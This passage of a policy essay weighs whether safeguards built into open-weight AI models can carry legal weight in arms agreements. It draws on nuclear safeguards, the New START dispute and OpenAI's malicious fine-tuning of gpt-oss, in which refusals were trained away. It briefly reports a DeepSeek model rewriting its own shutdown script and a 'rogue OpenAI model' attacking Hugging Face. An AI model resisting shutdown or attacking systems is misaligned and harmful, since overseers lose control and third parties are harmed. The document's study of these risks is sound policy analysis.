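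Hogue, Moran and colleagues explain in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits* that after safeguards on material end in a state with only the basic agreement, nobody reports on the material or checks it again. States that have also accepted the IAEA's additional protocol must still report where certain kinds of waste go and how they process them further.

The IAEA needed a numerical threshold to apply the phrase. In the 1990s, the United States calculated how dilute waste must be for recovering material from it to be at least as unattractive as secretly producing the material from ore or diverting it from elsewhere. In 2016, consultants to the IAEA recommended a wider margin. For enriched uranium and plutonium, they wanted recovering the material from waste to take ten times the effort of producing it from ore.

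Hogue and colleagues propose a formula for the limit:

$$T=c\,W\sum_{p=1}^{5}k_p\,E_p\,H_p\,V_p$$

$T$ is the highest concentration at which inspections may end, and $W$ reflects how much of the material a weapon needs. The sum runs over five processing steps, where $E_p$ is the effort a step takes compared with the same step for ore, $k_p$ is the step's share of the total, and $H_p$ and $V_p$ adjust for radiation and volume. The constant $c$ sets the limit for natural uranium in ore at 1,000 grams per tonne. Waste set in cement takes twice the effort of ore at a step that counts for 5% of the total, and the same effort at the others, so its limit is 5% higher, or 1,050 grams per tonne. The formula does not yet include the tenfold margin.

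Hogue and colleagues assumed commercially available equipment and the easiest known recovery method for each type of waste. They therefore estimated the worst case, whereas TAR's headline figure was an average over many attacks. They admit that their effort values are somewhat subjective, but another expert can replace any value and recalculate the limit.

A standard for AI models would have to state the required effort as an absolute amount instead of comparing it with the effort of other routes. The comparison makes sense for nuclear waste because the other routes are difficult and inspectors look for them. But a government that wants an unprotected AI model can often download one for free. Even a weak safeguard would pass the comparison, because breaking it is less attractive than downloading an unprotected model.

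### The owner as the adversary

Nuclear engineers also assess reactors and fuel plants for "proliferation resistance", meaning how much a design hinders anyone from using the plant to get weapons material. They treat the host state as the adversary. That state can give orders to the staff, keep visitors out and work on the problem for years, so no design feature is likely to stop it permanently. Assessors therefore consider design barriers together with inspection, because a barrier that forces the host to make slow or visible changes gives inspectors time to notice them.

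Most tests of safeguards on AI models, including TAR's, assume a weaker opponent than the agreement would face. No inspectors monitor a released model either, so delaying its conversion to weapons use gives no warning unless the agreement provides another way to detect the attempt.

### The dispute over disabled launchers

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, had no agreed measure of irreversibility. It allowed each side 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total. Either side could remove one from the count by destroying it or by "converting" it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Converting an AI model means the opposite, putting a civilian product to military use.

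The rules for destroying a bomber left little room for dispute. According to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, a party could eliminate a bomber by cutting off its wing or tail, or by cutting its body in two, at a place that was obviously not a joint. The pieces then had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days.

The rules for conversion were looser. The converting party had to make the launcher or bomber incapable of nuclear use in such a way "that the other Party can confirm the results of the conversion". It had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and open later ones to inspection for 30 days. If the other party questioned a new procedure, a joint commission would discuss it, but the converting party could continue during the discussion.

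The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, and re-equipped 41 B-52H bombers. As Pavel Podvig understood it in *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018), workers disabled the tubes by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut.

In February 2018 the United States reported exactly 800 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's foreign ministry replied that it could not confirm that the 97 uncounted launchers and bombers were unfit for nuclear use, according to TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*. Counting them would have brought the American total to 897. A year later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that the United States had ignored requests for a verifiable way to rule out their return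 to nuclear use. MPR News' *Russian official* (2019) quotes his estimate that they could carry up to 1,286 warheads, compared with a treaty limit of 1,550 for the whole deployed force.

According to Podvig, the United States did not dispute that it could reverse the work on the tubes. It argued that the treaty did not explicitly require the work to be irreversible and that Russia could inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists read the treaty the same way in *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019).

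Podvig at first sided largely with Russia and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after noticing that the treaty let a party choose among several procedures, including removing critical components. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that "there is no standard in New START" beyond the other side's confirmation. The IAEA's rule at least specifies who decides, whereas under New START each government could keep its own interpretation, and the dispute was unresolved when the treaty ended.

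The American argument also depended on inspections, which stopped. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia has failed to allow inspections since 2022. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. By the end of 2024 the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to TASS's *Russia's position on New START unchanged* (2026), so Russia no longer has a treaty right to check the bolts.

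### Five requirements for a safeguard

These precedents suggest five requirements for any test that gives a safeguard legal weight:

1. *The test names the adversary.* Reactor assessors name the host state. A result against hobbyists says nothing reliable about a weapons laboratory, and a test that leaves the attacker vague invites governments to read it as covering both.
2. *The test states the attack budget.* The statement should cover money, computation, staff, time and data, in absolute amounts, and the testers should use the cheapest attack they know.
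3. *Another party can repeat the test.* Russia had a right to confirm the American conversions but no agreed measure by which to do it. The parties should agree in advance which result counts as a pass.
4. *The result lasts as long as anyone relies on it.* The bolted tubes were acceptable to the United States as a permanent reduction, but the inspections behind them ended before the submarines did.
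5. *Others can notice a failure and remedy it.* Inspectors who found a missile in a disabled tube could have reported it, and their government could have demanded an explanation or responded in kind.

Tests of released models are easier to repeat than inspections of submarines, because every government can download the same file and run the same attacks without asking to enter a naval base. But governments cannot use the classified archive that a weapons laboratory would use, so rival testers would have to agree on a substitute and guess how much it understates the real threat. Repeating a set of attacks also confirms only that those attacks fail, the problem Rosati and colleagues found in certifying filtered models.

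### Why duration and remedy are hard after publication

Attacks get cheaper as people learn, but a published safeguard stays as it was. Suppose the agreement requires a safeguard to cost an attacker at least $B$ for $L$ years, and the cost of the cheapest attack falls by a factor of $r$ each year. The cost on the day of release, $C_0$, then has to satisfy

$$C_0\;\ge\;B\,r^{L}$$

If the cost of breaking a safeguard halves every year and must still be 10 million dollars after 15 years, the lifetime of New START, it has to start at about 328 billion dollars. For three years, it would have to start at 80 million. The halving is only an assumption, and real costs may fall more abruptly, as when Rosati and colleagues found a cheap way to speed up the retraining of a filtered model. Nobody can forecast when such a discovery will come, so even a large margin at release doesn't guarantee that a safeguard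 will last as long as required.

An agreement could let test results expire and require new tests every year. That works for a lift or an aircraft, because the owner must stop using it when the certificate lapses. When a model fails its yearly test, the developer can withdraw the file from its own website, but copies that others have already downloaded remain. If the failure is announced, the parties learn that they can no longer rely on the safeguard, but the states it was meant to hold back also learn that it can be broken.

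A safeguard's failure is even harder to notice if the attack is discovered in secret. Researchers usually publish successful attacks, but a weapons laboratory has every reason to hide its own. Even when an attack is publicly known, others can't tell who has used it, because the retraining can run on a few chips and breaks no seal that an inspector could check. A submarine, by contrast, can be inspected when it returns to port.

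No one can put the safeguard back, so the remedy has to be something else, such as resuming the inspections that the parties gave up. That remedy is useful only if

$$T_{\mathrm{notice}}+T_{\mathrm{restore}}<T_{\mathrm{break}}$$

where $T_{\mathrm{break}}$ is how long the state needs to defeat the safeguard, $T_{\mathrm{notice}}$ is how long the others take to notice the attempt, and $T_{\mathrm{restore}}$ is how long they need to bring the old controls back. If a state needs six months, and the others notice after four and take three to send inspectors back, they arrive a month late. The experience of New START suggests that the time to restore controls could be far longer than three months, because Russia refused to allow inspections in 2022 and was still refusing at the end of 2024. Governments would do better to keep their inspectors in place than to count on getting them back.

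### Whether the law can accept an imperfect barrier

Someone could object that this standard is impossible to meet, since the law often relies on imperfect barriers. Building regulations often require fire doors that hold for only 30 or 60 minutes. New START's inspections were also partial. American inspectors visiting a missile base chose one missile and counted its warheads, and they could check at most ten missiles a year. The State Department concedes that resuming inspections would not have removed all its uncertainty, but it considers them uniquely valuable and thinks the risk of detection can deter false declarations. Harack and colleagues also accept that all verification tools are imperfect and recommend combining them.

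How far the objection succeeds depends on the role, because the five requirements differ in strictness:

| Requirement | Condition of release | Fact that others rely on | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Individuals and small groups | The state that benefits when others relax their controls | Honest users, who must not lose the safeguard by accident |
| Attack budget | Up to 1 million dollars (OC3) | At least 10 million (OC4), or up to 1 billion (OC5) for a top priority | No minimum |
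| Who must be able to repeat the test | The regulator and outside laboratories | Every party, including rivals | A neutral expert with both the released and the suspect file |
| Duration | Until release, with a harder test for later models | As long as the controls stay relaxed | As long as the dated record of the original safeguard survives |
| Response to failure | Raise the standard for the next model | Restore the controls before the state finishes converting | Give the missing safeguard less weight as evidence |

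The objection is right when the safeguard is a condition of release. A government can require a safeguard that stops most individuals from converting a model to weapons use for a year, just as it can require a door that holds for half an hour. The requirement is worthwhile if it places little burden on legitimate users, even though it does not bind foreign states.

A safeguard can be even weaker if its purpose is to provide evidence of intent. The bolts on a submarine's launch tubes would not delay a navy for long, but if inspectors had found the covers open and the gas generators back in place, they could have ruled out an accident. The loss of a weak safeguard that ordinary use never removes is better evidence of intent than the loss of a strong one that harmless fine-tuning can wear away.

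The objection fails for a safeguard that replaces other controls. A fire door that holds for 30 minutes is enough because people can leave and firefighters can arrive in that time. New START's small samples were enough, while they lasted, because satellites, declarations and notifications provided much of the other information. If states give up their inspections in return for a safeguard, they lose the help that makes a temporary barrier acceptable. A safeguard could support reduced inspections only if the remaining inspections were frequent enough to satisfy the inequality above.

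Publication also removes a protection that governments usually want before they share sensitive technology. Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources depend mainly on whether the receiving state can credibly show that it will not use them against the sender, and that the sender must find the remaining risk tolerable. A public release goes to every state, including those that have made no promise and accept no inspection, so the safeguard would have to make up for all the missing assurances.

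Governments could still rely on a modest safeguard when they relax controls aimed at private actors. If a test showed that a safeguard stops groups with less than a million dollars, for example, they might drop identity checks on downloads while keeping every inspection of one another's laboratories. The safeguard would need to hold against a criminal syndicate, but not against a state. It would still last only until somebody published a cheap attack. Governments would then have to restore the checks for new downloads, and people who had already downloaded the model would keep it.

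## Duties to apply safeguards before release

A safeguard that stops small groups for a year is too weak to replace inspections between governments, but governments could still make it a condition of publishing a model. An agreement could do this in three ways:

- *Require a named technique.* Developers would have to apply a particular method, such as filtering weapons biology out of the training data.
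- *Require a test.* Skilled people with a stated attack budget would try to convert the model, and the developer could publish it only if they failed.
- *Withhold the most capable models.* Developers could not publish weights above a set level of capability unless they showed a margin of safety.

Each government would enforce the duty on the companies in its own territory.

### How the three duties differ

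A duty to use a named technique is the easiest kind to write and to follow. A developer knows before training starts what it has to do, and a small company can copy a published method. But a company can follow the rule without making its model any safer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI report that the company filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The team then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not halved, to stop refusing. After that training, the two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests. OpenAI would have met a duty to filter, with little measurable effect on what the model knew.

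A test measures the result and lets the developer choose the method. Its drawback is that a developer learns whether it has passed only after paying for the training run.

The duty to withhold asks for more than a pass. Let $K$ be the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish, $\hat c_B$ the highest score that testers reach with budget $B$, and $m$ the required margin. An ordinary test needs $\hat c_B<K$, while the duty to withhold needs

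$$\hat c_B+m\;\le\;K$$

If the limit is 70 and the testers reach 62, the model passes the ordinary test but fails one that adds a margin $m$ of 10, because 72 is over the limit. The margin allows for how much higher a better attacker could have scored. Nobody can measure that amount, so choosing $m$ takes judgement.

| Duty | What other governments would check | How a compliant developer could still publish a dangerous model |
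|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Training records and data | The method does not work on this model |
| Test at a stated budget | The test, by repeating it | An attacker has more money or better data than the testers |
| Withholding above a level | The test and the reasons for the margin | The margin is too small |

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025 is the best public example of one with a stated budget. Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they made the model as dangerous as they could and then measured the result. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of seven figures in dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

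Researchers used OpenAI's training tools to make three altered versions of the larger gpt-oss model. One no longer refused requests. A second was trained further in biology and in using a web browser. The third was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. The researchers compared these versions mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

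Extra training brought the model's refusals close to zero while it kept its general ability. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training made little difference to hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI published the weights.

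The model passed even though its refusals failed completely, because it was not capable enough to be dangerous without them. Such a test therefore creates a duty to build lasting safeguards only once models are capable enough to fail it. Wallace and colleagues expected that this might happen soon, writing that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

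They also list the limits of their attack. The training dataset was small and covered the necessary skills incompletely, the tools were simple, and they did no further pretraining, for example on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The last limit matters most for judging a filter, because the obvious way to attack one is to train the model on the text it removed.

A seven-figure computing budget falls between the OC3 and OC4 budgets, but a weapons laboratory could add more staff and its own archive. The High level concerns novices, so a model below it could still save professionals a lot of time. OpenAI also chose the attack, carried it out and judged the result itself, an arrangement other governments would be unlikely to accept.

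### A sample clause

A clause that required such a test might read:

> 1. No Party shall allow a developer in its territory to publish the weights of a covered model until two teams have tested it, one named by that Party and one by another Party.
> 2. Each team may use any method, including fine-tuning, and may spend up to $1 million and six months trying to raise the model's scores on the tests in Annex A.
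> 3. The model fails if either team raises any score above the limit in Annex B.
> 4. The teams shall report the scores to all Parties, keep their methods secret, and destroy every altered model.

Negotiators could argue over almost every phrase.

If the clause defines a "covered model" by the amount of computation used in training, developers can stop just short of the threshold. If it covers only the original developer, a second company can improve a harmless model and republish it without having to apply safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses the second gap by treating a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the model's provider, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI wrote together.

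A test budget of "$1 million and six months" is roughly that of an OC3 attacker. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer itself. Ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed, so a test that imitates only ordinary users would be pointless. A government worried about its rivals would want tests to imitate the strongest group, while one whose companies publish models would prefer a weaker one. The same sum in dollars buys more staff time in some countries than in others, so a fixed number of chip-hours and working months would be fairer.

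The "any method" clause does not mention data. To test a filter properly, the teams would need the text the developer removed. But giving a foreign team a sorted collection of weapons-relevant documents could do more harm than publishing the model.

*"One by another Party."* A rival's experts would get access to an unpublished model and might copy it. The developer would want to watch them work on its own premises, but they would not want to reveal their best attacks. The home team may not try very hard, and the foreign team may exaggerate its results to block a competitor. A neutral expert would therefore have to confirm an altered model's score before anyone destroyed the model.

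"The tests in Annex A" could cover weapons science but not the general staff's planning tool, which relies on skills that civilian customers also need.

If testers keep their methods secret, other parties cannot repeat the test, but a full report would serve as instructions for converting the model to weapons use. Wallace and colleagues described their work only in general terms and did not release the altered weights.

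The parties could set "the limit in Annex B" at a fixed level or by comparing each model with what people can already download. OpenAI gave extra weight to this comparison when it released gpt-oss. A comparison would avoid blocking a model that adds nothing new, but the permitted level would rise with every release.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has adopted a comparison of this kind. On 3 December 2026 the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It repeated its commitment to open weights but set conditions on releasing its strongest models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately in each area:

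| Level | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by its ethics committee |
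| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No release unless the analysis shows a safety margin, which the company records internally |

DeepSeek has committed itself to withholding L3 models. For L2 models, it prefers mitigations that still work after release. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

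Before publishing any model, DeepSeek must test it without the filters that protect its online service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. In an outside evaluation published in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the service's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

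Removing these filters shows how the downloaded file behaves, but not what the model could do after someone retrained it. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions malicious fine-tuning, so there is no public confirmation that DeepSeek requires tests that include it. Tse and colleagues describe worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI helped write that advice, so at least one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors has endorsed a stricter test in principle.

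The levels also shift as new models are released. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek gets approval to publish an L2 model that scores 65. After that, any model that scores 64 is L1 and needs no special approval. Three more five-point increases would bring open-weight models to 80. If closed models had reached 95 by then, no release along the way would have counted as L3. Wallace and colleagues warned about such gradual increases and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

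DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

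### Which existing rules bind

China's government gives general advice to publishers of open-weight models. In September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on rules for disclosing risks, specify prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. According to Actualno, version 3.0 was the first to include an official warning that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being switched off. China's binding rules mostly concern online services inside the country. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to.

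The EU has the only binding duty in this group that covers open weights. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and test them adversarially, and presumes such risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the exemption for open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk. The Act sets no attack budget. It also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict the conversions that an arms agreement would address.

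The United States has a voluntary review of frontier models before deployment, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He calls it voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other interventions. If he is right about both points, only companies that keep their weights private are under pressure to cooperate.

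The dialogue between the United States and China has not produced a duty to test either. American media reported that unexpected AI behaviour, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups were on the agenda for a summit in Beijing, but neither government confirmed this. In September Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Testing before release would fit the reported topic of misuse, but an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

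| Measure | Legal force | Effect on open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | None | Tests and approvals that the company can change |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Advice | Guidance on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluation and adversarial testing if the model has systemic risk |
| US review | Voluntary | Apparently none |
| US–China dialogue | None | None so far |

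Özcan and colleagues compared the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard for when a developer may publish an advanced model's weights.

### What any party can inspect

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are nevertheless a good subject for an agreement between rivals. Loke studies Chinese AI governance, and Casper co-wrote several of the tampering studies described earlier. They reason that governments that distrust each other can agree only on what they can check. Checking a closed model requires trust in the company or special infrastructure, but researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard.

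They add that both governments want open models to flourish and would suffer from a public backlash if one caused a disaster. They suggest starting with a technical working group instead of a treaty. The group would share concerns and practices, and perhaps later write common standards for high-risk models. They admit that either side might use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

The argument that outsiders could verify compliance is strong, though limited. If a Chinese company falsely claimed that its model had passed the sample clause's test, American researchers could expose the claim by attacking the published file, and Chinese researchers could do the same to an American company. No comparable check exists for warheads or closed models.

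But the public can inspect a model's file only after it is published, when nobody can take it back. Testing before release means examining a model that is still secret, which brings back the trust problems that Loke and Casper hope to avoid. Public inspection therefore works as an audit that can damage a dishonest developer's reputation and justify stricter treatment of its next model.

Inspection also covers only the published file. It cannot show what a weapons laboratory later did with its own copy, or whether the developer kept the original version without the safeguard.

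### Restricting training instead

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI limits training, whether or not anyone releases the resulting model, and relies on the monitoring of chips instead of safeguards in the weights. A government could not avoid the limits by asking a domestic company for the version of a model without safeguards, because the limits would apply to training that version.

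The two approaches also catch different conversions. Suppose an attacker spent $1 million on computing, the bottom of the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed, at $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100. That would buy 500,000 chip-hours, or about $1.8\times10^{24}$ operations at the chip's nominal speed, which is 18 times the draft's limit on further training of an existing model. Even at a tenth of that speed, the attacker would exceed the limit. The sixteen chips that the draft allows outside declared facilities would take about three and a half years to supply those hours.

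MIRI's limits could therefore catch the large-scale retraining that OpenAI imitated, but not the far smaller runs that can be enough to convert a model. The sample clause could prevent the release of a model that small runs would make dangerous, but it would not stop any government from training one for itself. A party to both agreements would also need permission to run the clause's tests, which could exceed the limit on training.

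A duty to apply safeguards before release would also be politically easier to accept than MIRI's halt, largely because it would require less of the most powerful parties. It would leave their research alone, whereas the halt would require the leading countries to give up a great deal and accept monitoring of their data centres.

### Objections to a duty before release

The most familiar objection is that developers outside the agreement would go on publishing unprotected models, which anyone could use instead. MacCarthy replies that a ban could still reach websites that distribute weights and cloud companies that run them, so most users would find a forbidden model as inconvenient as other illegal goods. He also suggests requiring safety tests for access to the American market, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply. His reply is convincing for businesses and casual users,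 but not for a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy and its own computers.

He is less persuasive on another objection, that safety rules are pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. He answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning services or distillation. But only the company running a closed model can respond when this happens. A better answer is to test the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did.

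Others fear losing the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues describe four: outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study the model's workings, users can adapt it and keep their data at home, and power spreads beyond a few companies and countries. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports a recent security example, in which Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restricted such work. This is a good reason to set the limit for hacking ability carefully, but it has little bearing on biological weapons, where far fewer defenders need the restricted knowledge.

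A duty to apply safeguards can limit or delay a model's release without banning it. Özcan and colleagues propose tying a model's degree of openness to its demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after its safety evaluations. This approach delays public use by some months but gives defenders time to prepare.

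The industry took its case to Washington in July 2026. On 22 July more than 200 startups opposed a ban on foreign models, arguing that it would weaken startups and create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter with 25 signatories. According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open-weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), they admitted that open weights carry distinct risks but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that relying only on closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open ones.

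*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported that day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter. A later headline in TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that OpenAI had quietly signed. Many signatories have a commercial interest in openness, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models, while closed developers have the opposite interest. These interests don't settle the argument. The letter attacks "premature restrictions" and prohibition, whereas the sample clause would forbid only models that fail a test.

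The objection about competition is stronger when it concerns cost. Testing by two teams at $1 million each would add less than 3% to the reported price of pretraining GPT-4. But O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 128 chips for five days, which would cost about $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the same test would cost about 65 times as much as the training. Without an exemption for small models, universities and startups would stop publishing models, while large companies would barely be affected. The competitive advantage of closed models would shrink further if they faced a comparable review, as MacCarthy recommends.

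States without large developers object for a different reason. A developer's own government can still get access to a withheld model, so the duty would deny other countries a capability that the strongest parties keep. Those countries would probably want something in return, such as guaranteed access to the withheld models or limits on how the developer's government may use them. A rule that applies only to publication would provide neither.
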